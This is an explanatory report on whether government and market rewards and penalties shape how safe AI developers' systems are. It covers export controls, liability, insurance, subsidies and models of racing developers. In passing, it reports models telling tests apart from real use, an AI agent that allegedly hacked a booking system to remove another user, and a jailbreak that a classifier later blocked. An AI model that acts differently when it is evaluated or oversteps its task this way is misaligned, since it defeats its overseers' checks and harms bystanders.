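# Whether government and market treatment of AI developers shapes the safety of the systems they build

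## What is being asked, and what would count as an effect

A small number of developers, the largest of which include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train the general-purpose AI models behind today's chatbots, coding tools and automated agents. Other businesses, known as downstream firms, adapt these models or build products on them. Developers sell to governments, obey or dispute their laws, and sometimes receive government funding. They also depend on customers, investors and a limited pool of skilled staff. Any of these parties can reward or penalise a developer. It is hard to establish whether this treatment changes how safe a developer's systems are, partly because "safe" has several meanings and partly because many steps separate a government contract, for example, from an accident it might help prevent.

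### How governments and markets treat developers

Governments buy and subsidise AI, and they can take AI products off the market. In August 2026 the US Department of Defense added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the rival model Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of equity into a project to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). A US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for most of three weeks.

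Some penalties are milder. Italy fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million under data-protection law, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), which also describes settlements in wrongful-death lawsuits. The European Union put ChatGPT on its list of digital services that face closer legal scrutiny, and it was the first chatbot listed, according to *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (CNA, 2026). Officials can also praise a company. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the June order, he credited Anthropic in his letter with working closely with the government to address the risks, according to *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026).

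The most direct market reward is a sale. Anthropic's September 2026 release cut costs for some users, adjusted the models' safety interventions and added privacy safeguards for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the package as a possible new playbook, in which developers must address customers' concerns as well as offer a smarter model. Investors react to restraint as well as to growth. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of several leading developers called for slower development. Staff can apply pressure by speaking out, leaving or declining to join. That same month, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company,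 echoed the warning. Insurance is the least developed of these channels. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a rule that would require developers to carry insurance. Insurers that could tell which developers were careless would charge them more.

This report counts a reward or penalty as a signal if the developer can link it to its own conduct. Many signals concern conduct that has little to do with safety. *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Canada's fund for AI computing will pay more to firms that use computers owned and run in Canada. In an earlier South Korean contest for state-funded chips, judges gave up to 40 points for benchmark scores, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user assessment. They dropped one of four teams, Motif Technologies, which had strong benchmark results but lower marks for usability,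 according to the Korean-language report *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). Subsidies like these may still affect safety, but only as a side effect.

### From signal to harm avoided

A signal makes people safer only if four things happen in sequence. The signal must lead the developer to expect a gain or a loss. That expectation must change a safety choice, meaning a decision about how to train, test, secure, release or restrict a system. The choice must change some property of the system, and that change must prevent harm.

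The June 2026 order illustrates each step and the limits of what is known. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, and to Claude Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system underneath it. The order barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check nationality in real time and therefore suspended both models for everyone. The government had sent a signal, and Anthropic had suffered an obvious commercial loss.

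Anthropic then made several safety choices. It agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also added a classifier, a separate program that screens what passes through the model. The government had been concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its own safeguards. The classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to a figure quoted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Adding it changed a property of the system, though the figure covers only one technique.

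No one knows whether the suspension prevented any harm. To find out, someone would have to estimate how many attackers would have used the jailbreak, what damage they would have done, and how many switched to another technique or another company's model. The suspension also deprived defenders of the same tools.

Most research tests only one step between how developers are treated and how safe their systems are. A fall in share prices shows that investors punish something, but not whether managers then behave differently. A count of new safety policies is evidence about developers' choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025. But it found limited evidence that current risk management works in practice, because few bodies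 collect incident reports or monitor what companies do.

Four transitions separate the signal from the harm avoided, and small doubts about each add up. To use an invented figure, if each transition had an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole sequence would hold about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). This is a reason to be wary of anyone who demonstrates one transition convincingly and then assumes the others.

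### Four things people call safety

People who argue about whether a developer is "safe" often mean different things. One is the model's behaviour, including what it refuses, whether it follows instructions, and what it does when it acts on its own. Filters such as the Fable 5 classifier count as part of this behaviour, since a user deals with the model and its filters as one system.

Another is the work a developer does before release to test for dangerous abilities, protect the model from theft and decide who gets access. This work can change while the model's underlying abilities stay the same. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos class of models to only a handful of organisations, saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient, then released a public version with new safeguards less than three months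 later.

Use restrictions are contract terms or policies that forbid customers certain uses. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. A model can still be able to do what its contract forbids, and comply when asked. The last of the four is public commitments, especially safety frameworks, in which a developer states which tests and safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The developer may later keep, weaken or drop these commitments.

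A signal can change one of these without changing the others. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract documents Biddle obtained. That request concerned the model's own behaviour, whereas a use restriction would have changed only the contract. OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

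Even within one category, it can be hard to tell whether a change makes a system more or less safe. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology questions by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A count of refusals cannot show whether nearly all the removed blocks had been stopping harmless questions, which would make the model more useful with little loss of safety, or whether some had been stopping dangerous ones, which would make it less safe.

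### Changing conduct or changing who grows

Signals can change the safety of the systems in use in two ways. An incentive effect occurs when a developer changes its safety choices because it expects a reward or a penalty. A selection effect occurs when the systems in use become more or less safe because some developers grow and others shrink. This can happen even if no developer changes its behavior.

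Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, each have half the market. Alder's system causes 2 harmful incidents per million uses and Birch's causes 10, so the average is 6. Large customers then announce that they will favour whichever system causes fewer incidents.

| | Alder: incidents, share | Birch: incidents, share | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 2, 50% | 10, 50% | 6 |
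| Incentive effect only | 2, 50% | 6, 50% | 4 |
| Selection effect only | 2, 75% | 10, 25% | 4 |
| Both | 2, 75% | 6, 25% | 3 |

In the second row, Birch improves its safeguards to keep its customers. In the third, it does nothing and loses half of them to Alder. The market average falls to 4 in both cases, so telling the two effects apart requires tracking each developer's incident rate and market share separately. When both effects operate, the average falls by 3, not by 4 (the sum of the two separate falls), because the customers who leave Birch are leaving a system that has already improved.

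Both routes can also raise the average. If customers preferred the system that refuses least, and that system was Birch's, a 75 per cent share for Birch would raise the average to 8 without anybody becoming more careless. The total number of incidents can also rise while the average per use falls. If the number of uses doubles and the average falls from 6 to 4, there will be a third more incidents than before.

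### What evidence would have to show

A convincing case for an effect needs a change that came after the signal, a comparison with developers that did not receive it, and a check on other causes. The timing fits in the Fable 5 episode, since the classifier arrived after the order and before its removal. But timing is less decisive than it looks, because a developer that expects a penalty may act early, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then miss a real incentive effect.

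Comparing developers is the harder part. Suppose a regulator fines Birch, and Birch raises its security staff from 20 to 40 over the next year, while Alder, which was not fined, goes from 20 to 35. Birch added 20 people and Alder added 15, so the comparison attributes 5 of Birch's hires to the fine. But if Alder hired because it had watched what happened to Birch, the comparison misses most of the effect. Penalties are supposed to deter other companies too, so this problem will come up often. Real developers also rarely divide into treated and untreated groups. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that the US government also delayed OpenAI models in 2026, so OpenAI is a poor example of a company the government left alone.

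The most obvious other cause is that the models keep changing. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A researcher who credited those safeguards to a fine or a contract from the same months would probably be wrong. Penalties also tend to fall on developers with a visible problem, who have their own reasons to fix it. Anthropic might have blocked the jailbreak without any order, perhaps more slowly and without taking the model away from its users.

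There are so few large developers that statistics will seldom answer the question. Much of the evidence has to come from tracing decisions through documents, dates and the accounts of people involved, and the companies giving those accounts have an interest in how they are interpreted. Improvement is also hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result after a signal may overstate how much the system improved.

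### Why the market alone is expected to fall short

External harm is harm to people other than the developer and its customers. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and would prevent $6 million in losses to the developer and its customers and another $20 million in losses to everyone else. Society would be $16 million better off with the safeguard. But a developer that considers only its own profit won't buy it, because even if its customers paid for everything they saved, it would recover at most $6 million.

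Bengio and colleagues give the present-day example of fake intimate images, which cause the person depicted psychological and social harm that the price of the software does not reflect. They expect private incentives to prevent harm to be weakest where the harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Competition weakens these incentives further, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Courts could in principle make the developer pay for the harm, but it remains unclear how well existing liability law does this when responsibility is divided among the developer, the firm that built the application, the organisation that deployed it and the user.

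A related problem is that a developer that pays for a basic advance in safety cannot keep all of the benefit, because rivals can learn from it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that these spillovers and high upfront costs probably mean too little exploratory safety research gets done.

The market provides some safety without government intervention. In the formal model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), downstream firms bear costs when an AI model is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the developer invests in safety to earn the higher fee. Safety can also be a by-product of competition. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) suggests that developers competing to sell better coding assistants may end up with models that are easier to control. Both routes require that someone paying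 for the model cares about the property in question, and a person depicted in a fake image, for example, is usually not a customer of anyone involved.

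## The incentive argument: when rewards and penalties make safety pay

A court, a regulator or a large buyer can give a developer a reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers, either by charging it for the damage or by rewarding the safeguard. The argument is that a developer weighs the money or time that safety requires against what it expects to gain or lose, and that governments and markets change its safety choices by changing those gains and losses.

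Delay may be the largest cost of safety work. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026) that developers have a few months after releasing a model to earn back what it cost, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasts 20 weeks, four more weeks of testing use up a fifth of it. Safety research also competes for computing power. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured, then gave the team 1 to 2 per cent.

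### Where spending stops

A simple model of one developer facing one risk makes the weighing explicit. The developer picks its safety spending, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(L, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of the harm, which falls as spending rises, and q is the chance that someone makes the developer pay for it. L is the size of the harm in dollars and A is what the developer owns. The last term is the smaller of L and A, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

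Baker (2026) illustrates this with numbers in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*. A harm of $5 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so the expected harm is $500 million. Baker's results imply that every $20 million of safety spending divides the chance by ten, so each extra $1 million removes about 11 per cent of the remaining expected harm. If the developer would have to pay for the whole harm, the first million saves it about $54 million, and each later million saves less. After $35.2 million of spending, the remaining expected loss is about $8.7 million. Another million would save the developer slightly less than it costs, so the developer stops there, even though further spending would still make people safer.

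A developer stops spending on safety sooner when it expects a smaller loss. Optimism can have this effect because p in the formula is the developer's estimate, not the true chance. A developer that put the chance at 1 in a million would expect to lose only $5 million. Its first $1 million of safety spending would reduce that expected loss by about $500,000, so it would spend nothing.

### Evidence from manufacturers and medical devices

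Real managers do not solve this equation, but it implies that companies in any industry should work harder on design when they expect to pay more for the harm their products cause. Viscusi and Moore tested a similar idea in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), which compared US manufacturers facing different liability costs. At low to moderate costs, companies with more liability did more research and introduced more new products. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent. At very high levels, more liability was associated with less innovation.

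The increase was concentrated in research on products rather than on manufacturing processes. This fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits over defective designs. But the study compared companies that may have differed in other ways, and it measured research and new products, not injuries.

Galasso and Luo later used changes in the law and in litigation to better identify cause and effect. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) examined US states that had limited the damages patients could win from doctors and hospitals. Patenting of medical devices fell by about 14 per cent, with the strongest effect in medical fields where malpractice claims were most likely. The limits protected the device makers' customers rather than the device makers themselves. A plausible explanation is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less reason to pay for devices that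 reduce the risk of injury. If so, liability can influence a manufacturer through its customers, and a downstream firm's concerns about liability might influence an AI developer in the same way.

Their study of medical implants, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found the opposite effect. Around 1990, lawsuits over failed jaw implants and silicone breast implants reached the large chemical companies that supplied the materials. These companies got very little revenue from implants, and several stopped supplying implant makers. Patenting of implants then fell by 36 per cent relative to other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of such materials did not change significantly. Liability had led suppliers to leave the implant market instead of making implants safer. An AI developer that earned little from medical advice, for example, might respond to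 large liability claims by forbidding that use.

A third study by the same pair, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), comes closest to measuring safety itself. In late 2009 the US press reported that hospital CT scanners had exposed patients to far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo found that patents and new products designed to reduce the dose then increased relative to those for comparable devices, because manufacturers were responding to greater concern among hospitals and patients.

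So companies respond to expected losses, at least where the danger is familiar and the victims can sue. How much they respond depends on the size of the loss and on whether they can leave the market. But neither the implant suppliers nor the scanner makers faced a harm that would cost several times what the company was worth.

### Harms too large to pay for

*Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (Ball, 2026) argues that markets and tort law, under which victims sue for harm, often do a poor job of limiting catastrophic risks. In an example from Ball that Baker quotes, a malicious user carries out a cyberattack with an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company can lose at most 16 per cent of the harm. If there is only an even chance that a court will hold it responsible, its expected loss is 8 per cent. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.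 It cannot pay for the full harm, and the part it could never pay does not deter it.

Ball's valuation is out of date. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion by October 2026, according to Katie Couric Media's *Anthropic's Record $2 Trillion Stock Market Listing Highlights the Growing Risks* (2026), and that valuation raises the two figures to 40 and 20 per cent. Victims could collect much less than the company's value, because most of it consists of expected profits that would vanish in a disaster. The company's November share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), and that sum would cover under 2 per cent of the damage. To allow for the vanished profits, Baker halves the $800 billion and treats $400 billion as the most the company can lose. But this confuses compensation with deterrence, because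 shareholders whose $800 billion company collapses lose the full $800 billion, however little the victims recover.

The table shows the model's results for these cases, assuming the developer is certain to be held responsible. The spending figures in the top and bottom rows are Baker's, and the rest follow from the same assumptions.

| Most the developer can lose | Its expected loss before spending | Safety spending | Chance of harm afterwards |
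|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion (the full harm) | $500 million | $35.2 million | 1 in 576,000 |
| $2 trillion | $200 million | $27.2 million | 1 in 230,000 |
| $800 billion | $80 million | $19.3 million | 1 in 92,000 |
| $400 billion | $40 million | $13.3 million | 1 in 46,000 |

The bottom row also describes an $800 billion company with an even chance of escaping blame. Such a company bears 8 per cent of the harm but still spends 38 per cent of what it should on safety, because the first dollars reduce risk the most. Ball's conclusion that developers have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophe is therefore too strong, as Baker also argues. But the remaining risk is more than twelve times as high as it would be if the developer had to pay for all the harm.

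The cap also distorts which precautions a developer takes. A judgment-proof developer has some reason to make disasters less likely but almost none to limit their damage. Suppose a safeguard would cut the damage from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion without making the attack any less likely. An $800 billion company would be ruined either way, so it gains nothing by installing the safeguard.

Most harms would not cost more than an AI developer could pay. According to Lawfare, Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A $2 trillion company could in principle be made to pay for all of the hurricane damage but only an eighth of the pandemic's cost. A start-up worth $1 billion would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed, in both cases and in many smaller ones.

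For the most extreme harms, the size of the company no longer matters. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that nobody could sue over human extinction, or over a catastrophe that had destroyed the courts, so q in the formula is zero. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil grants that extinction would kill a developer's staff too, but replies that people do not weigh their own deaths as heavily as they should weigh the deaths of eight billion others.

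### What the courts would have to decide

Even when a developer could afford to pay for a harm, its incentive to prevent that harm depends heavily on how courts assign blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a minor case from Australia, in which a user asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If a court split the blame for such an act, a developer that expected to pay a quarter of the damages would have roughly the same incentive to prevent it as one with a 25 per cent chance of paying them all.

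Lawyers also disagree about whether developers should face strict liability or negligence. Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Lawfare explains that courts judge reasonable care partly by statutes, expert opinion and industry customs. Weil argues that building powerful systems that nobody understands is an abnormally dangerous activity, which would justify strict liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence for general-purpose models, partly because it accounts better for the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. A developer does not collect those benefits, so making it pay for every harm could discourage useful work.

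Negligence has another advantage in the model. Suppose courts define reasonable care as the $35.2 million of precautions in the top row of the table. A $2 trillion developer that takes them pays $35.2 million and escapes liability. If it ignores the standard, its best option is to spend $27.2 million on precautions and accept a remaining expected loss of $8.7 million, for a total of $35.9 million. Complying saves it $0.7 million, so it will comply and take more care than it would under strict liability. An $800 billion developer will not comply, because ignoring the standard costs it only $28 million in total. Negligence can thus partly make up for the judgment-proof problem, but only for large developers, and only if courts set the standard well. Courts would look to industry customs, which in a young industry are largely set by the developers themselves.

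### Making the developer pay before the disaster

A developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe after it happens, so Weil would make it pay earlier through punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it had taken as well as for the harm.

In Ball's example, the company could not pay for $4.2 trillion of the harm. Since the catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected value of that unpaid part is $420 million. If the same weakness also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller incident, an award of $42 billion after each such incident would restore the missing incentive, and the company could afford it. The method works only for dangers that cause small incidents much more often than catastrophes. If the two were equally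 rare, the award would have to be $4.2 trillion, which the company could not pay.

A judge setting punitive damages would have to quantify a disaster that did not happen. Very large awards would also be hard to sustain, because the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. And the developer might prevent the small incidents without reducing the underlying danger. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a potential problem. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one.

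Compulsory insurance, with higher premiums for careless developers, would spread the payment over time. According to a summary on the website that published Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Weil prefers insurance to audits by firms that developers choose, because an insurer's own money depends on its assessment. But if the law requires $10 billion of cover, the insurer has no more reason than the developer to worry about damage above that amount. Insurance also weakens the incentive for care if premiums do not closely follow the developer's conduct.

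Insurers are not ready for this role. They have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risks, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Many are retreating from AI cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A few specialists do sell AI cover. Armilla, for example, offers policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for businesses sued by customers after an AI tool underperforms.

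These exclusions could make a downstream firm more careful about which model it buys, since it would bear the loss itself. But they apply equally to careful and careless developers. The specialist policies do involve assessing particular systems, but they cover ordinary business losses, not catastrophes.

Several proposals try to put prices on AI risks that lack them. Carpenter notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests doing the same for the most severe AI risks. That could produce better estimates of the damage, though estimating its likelihood would remain difficult. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government act as the insurer and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk in a survey that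 rewards answers more common than the respondents had predicted, which is meant to encourage honesty. Because each developer pays in advance, the possibility of bankruptcy after a disaster no longer limits its incentive to reduce risk. But even if the experts answer honestly, they may all be wrong.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make all the leading developers jointly liable for any damages that an insolvent one could not pay, giving each a financial reason to monitor the others. But a careful developer would also pay for its rivals' mistakes, and a loss on the scale of the pandemic could still exceed their combined assets.

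Independent checks of developers' safety claims would make the work of insurers, courts and regulators easier. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission compliance audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes an earlier proposal by Ball to reward certified developers by exempting them from liability when other people misuse their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This exemption would remove most of the incentive to exceed the required standard. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) objects that developers would be paying the verifiers who assess them, an arrangement he compares with that of the credit-rating agencies.

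### Taxes and compulsory testing

A government could also tax the danger directly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* why this is difficult when developers and the public disagree about the risk. In their model, a single developer can release a product to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm.

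Suppose access to the product is worth $20 to each user. The public expects each use to cause $30 of harm to other people, while the developer expects $5. If the government charges for actual damage after it occurs, the developer expects a bill of $5 and releases the product. If the public turned out to be right, the developer would have to pay the full bill, but the harm would already have happened. This failure would occur even if the developer had unlimited money and could not go bankrupt.

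A $30 tax collected before release would stop it. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that such taxes can lead to too much experimentation. They assume that an optimistic developer also expects test results to reassure the public, so the developer overvalues testing and may try the product on too many people. The regulator cannot fix this with a better tax because it cannot observe what the developer believes.

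Their solution is to regulate the release decision directly instead of its price. The regulator either approves the product or requires a trial of a specified size. After a trial, the regulator either permits full release or withdraws the product. In the model, this produces the best outcome for society, judged by the public's beliefs about the risk.

That result depends on being able to reverse a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have already downloaded. The result also assumes a regulator that is competent and acts in the public interest. Ball doubts that an American regulator would be either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests advanced models, had a budget of less than $10 million when he wrote in May 2026. He also argues that a government with sole power over releases would be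 tempted to keep the most capable models for itself, since its own hackers benefit when other people's software is insecure.

### Rewarding safety

The last group of proposals would reward developers for safety instead of charging them for harm. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, calls this catalytic regulation. He argues that it suits the present mood in Washington, where politicians resist restrictions on companies that compete with Chinese rivals. He would give tax credits for safety research and tax relief to customers who buy certified systems. Developers with a good safety record would get priority in government purchasing and faster security clearances.

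In theory, a tax credit has an advantage over a penalty because it works even on a judgment-proof company. If the government refunds half of every dollar spent on safety, the developer keeps spending until another dollar saves it only 50 cents. In the table's bottom row, this raises spending from $13.3 million to $19.3 million, as much as doubling the company's possible losses would. To reach the full $35.2 million, the credit would have to cover 92 per cent of the cost.

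Arbel cites the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as a precedent, which subsidised research into rare diseases through a tax credit. He argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent each additional dollar. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades.

A tax office can tell more easily whether a company is studying a rare disease than whether it is doing safety research. Arbel regards this as the most serious objection, because many safety tests largely track a model's general ability. He proposes audits, and adds that developers already spend so much on making models more capable that elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But a developer could just claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway, and the public would pay without getting any additional safety.

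Arbel also proposes a presidential medal and a public ranking, because he believes companies compete for prestige as well as money. As a precedent, he cites a US programme that recognises workplaces with good safety practices. Its members have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industries' averages, but this is weak evidence that recognition improves safety, because a good safety record is one of the conditions for joining. His other example is the Baldrige award for quality in business, which carries no cash prize. An estimate commissioned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, put its benefit at 820 times its cost.

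## How competition and supply chains change the response

The model in the previous section had a single developer deciding how much to spend on safety. Real developers also watch their rivals, and they share safety work with the downstream firms that build on their models. A signal that would make a lone developer more careful may have little effect once these other companies react, and can sometimes make the final product less safe.

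Economists study such reactions with formal models in which each company makes the most profitable choice given what the others do. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and some of the models below contradict each other.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of a race to build advanced AI in 2016. Each team decides how many precautions to take, and precautions reduce both the risk of disaster and the team's chance of winning. Polborn (2025) explains in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that only one team can succeed in this model, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Armstrong and his co-authors mainly wanted to know how each team's choice depends on what it knows about its own and its rivals' positions.

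*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI will be catastrophic. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

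If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its budget into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Past a certain number of firms, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

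In this invented example, a firm expects to lose less by joining the race to build AGI than by staying out, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if it goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm $300 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe is 30 per cent. Achieving AGI is therefore worth minus $20 billion on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300). A firm that stays out expects to lose $90 billion (0.3 × 300), because its rivals carry on without it. If it joins with a one in five chance of winning, its share of the prize is worth $14 billion on average (0.2 × 0.7 × 100), which reduces its expected loss to $76 billion. Joining remains worthwhile unless the firm's entry raises the chance of a catastrophe above about 34 per cent.

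*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning. If everyone suffers the same catastrophe no matter who causes it, each player expects the same loss whether it races or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. Making the catastrophe seem worse would then persuade nobody to slow down. But this holds exactly only if a player's own racing adds nothing to the risk. In the example above, a firm whose entry added five percentage points to the risk would do better to stay out. Fines and damages do affect the choice, because a developer can avoid them by not causing the harm.

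Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe because the firms spend some of them on safety. In a crowded market, extra resources raise the risk. A tax or a limit on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely when there are few firms, as could a subsidy when there are many.

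Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious government-backed project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such policies improve welfare in only some environments.

### Whether more rivals add to the danger

A year earlier, Polborn had reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In his 2025 model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions cost nothing and make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted technology. If there is no catastrophe, players with more powerful technology are more likely to win the prize.

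A lone developer would be more cautious than competing ones, but the most dangerous number of competitors is two. As the number grows, slightly loosening precautions raises a competitor's chance of winning by less. In the simplest version of the model, loosening them by 1 per cent adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of winning against one rival but only 0.09 points against nine. However, Polborn's formula implies that two competitors are more dangerous than three only if the one keenest to win values victory less than avoiding the catastrophe.

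In this model, the player keenest to win determines how everyone else behaves. A player more cautious than its rivals loses some of its chance of winning without reducing the risk, so all players end up with equally loose restrictions. A penalty could change everyone's conduct if it made the most reckless developer value winning less, but penalising a developer already inclined to be careful would change nothing.

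*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that the effect of extra rivals also depends on whether each one adds danger of its own. If the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers, each developer races harder as others join. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

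### When one developer holds back

Gan's main calculation compares a race between AI developers with a rule that binds them all. Three developers each spend a fixed 5 per cent of their computing power on safety and choose what share to spend on making models more capable. Their total computing power doubles every six months. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so slower developers reach each level of capability better prepared.

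Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If all the developers instead followed the pace that was best for them jointly, it would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 per cent. Requiring every developer to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, without slowing development, lowers the risk only to 53.6 per cent.

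The developers go too fast for two reasons. Each wants to beat the others to the prize, and each ignores the losses that a catastrophe would impose on its rivals. Removing the competition for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but its contribution is smaller if it is removed second. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. This implies that making developers count their rivals' losses would close roughly 60 per cent of the gap even if the competition continued. That figure rises to about 80 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

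So a charge for risk could still have a large effect in a race, if anyone could collect it. The calculation leaves out losses to the public, which a well-designed charge would include. But a court could not collect such a charge after the kind of catastrophe Gan has in mind, for the reasons given in the previous section.

A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partially. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. In their model, when one developer credibly commits to safety, its competitors slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan cautions that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided and will not always reinforce restraint.

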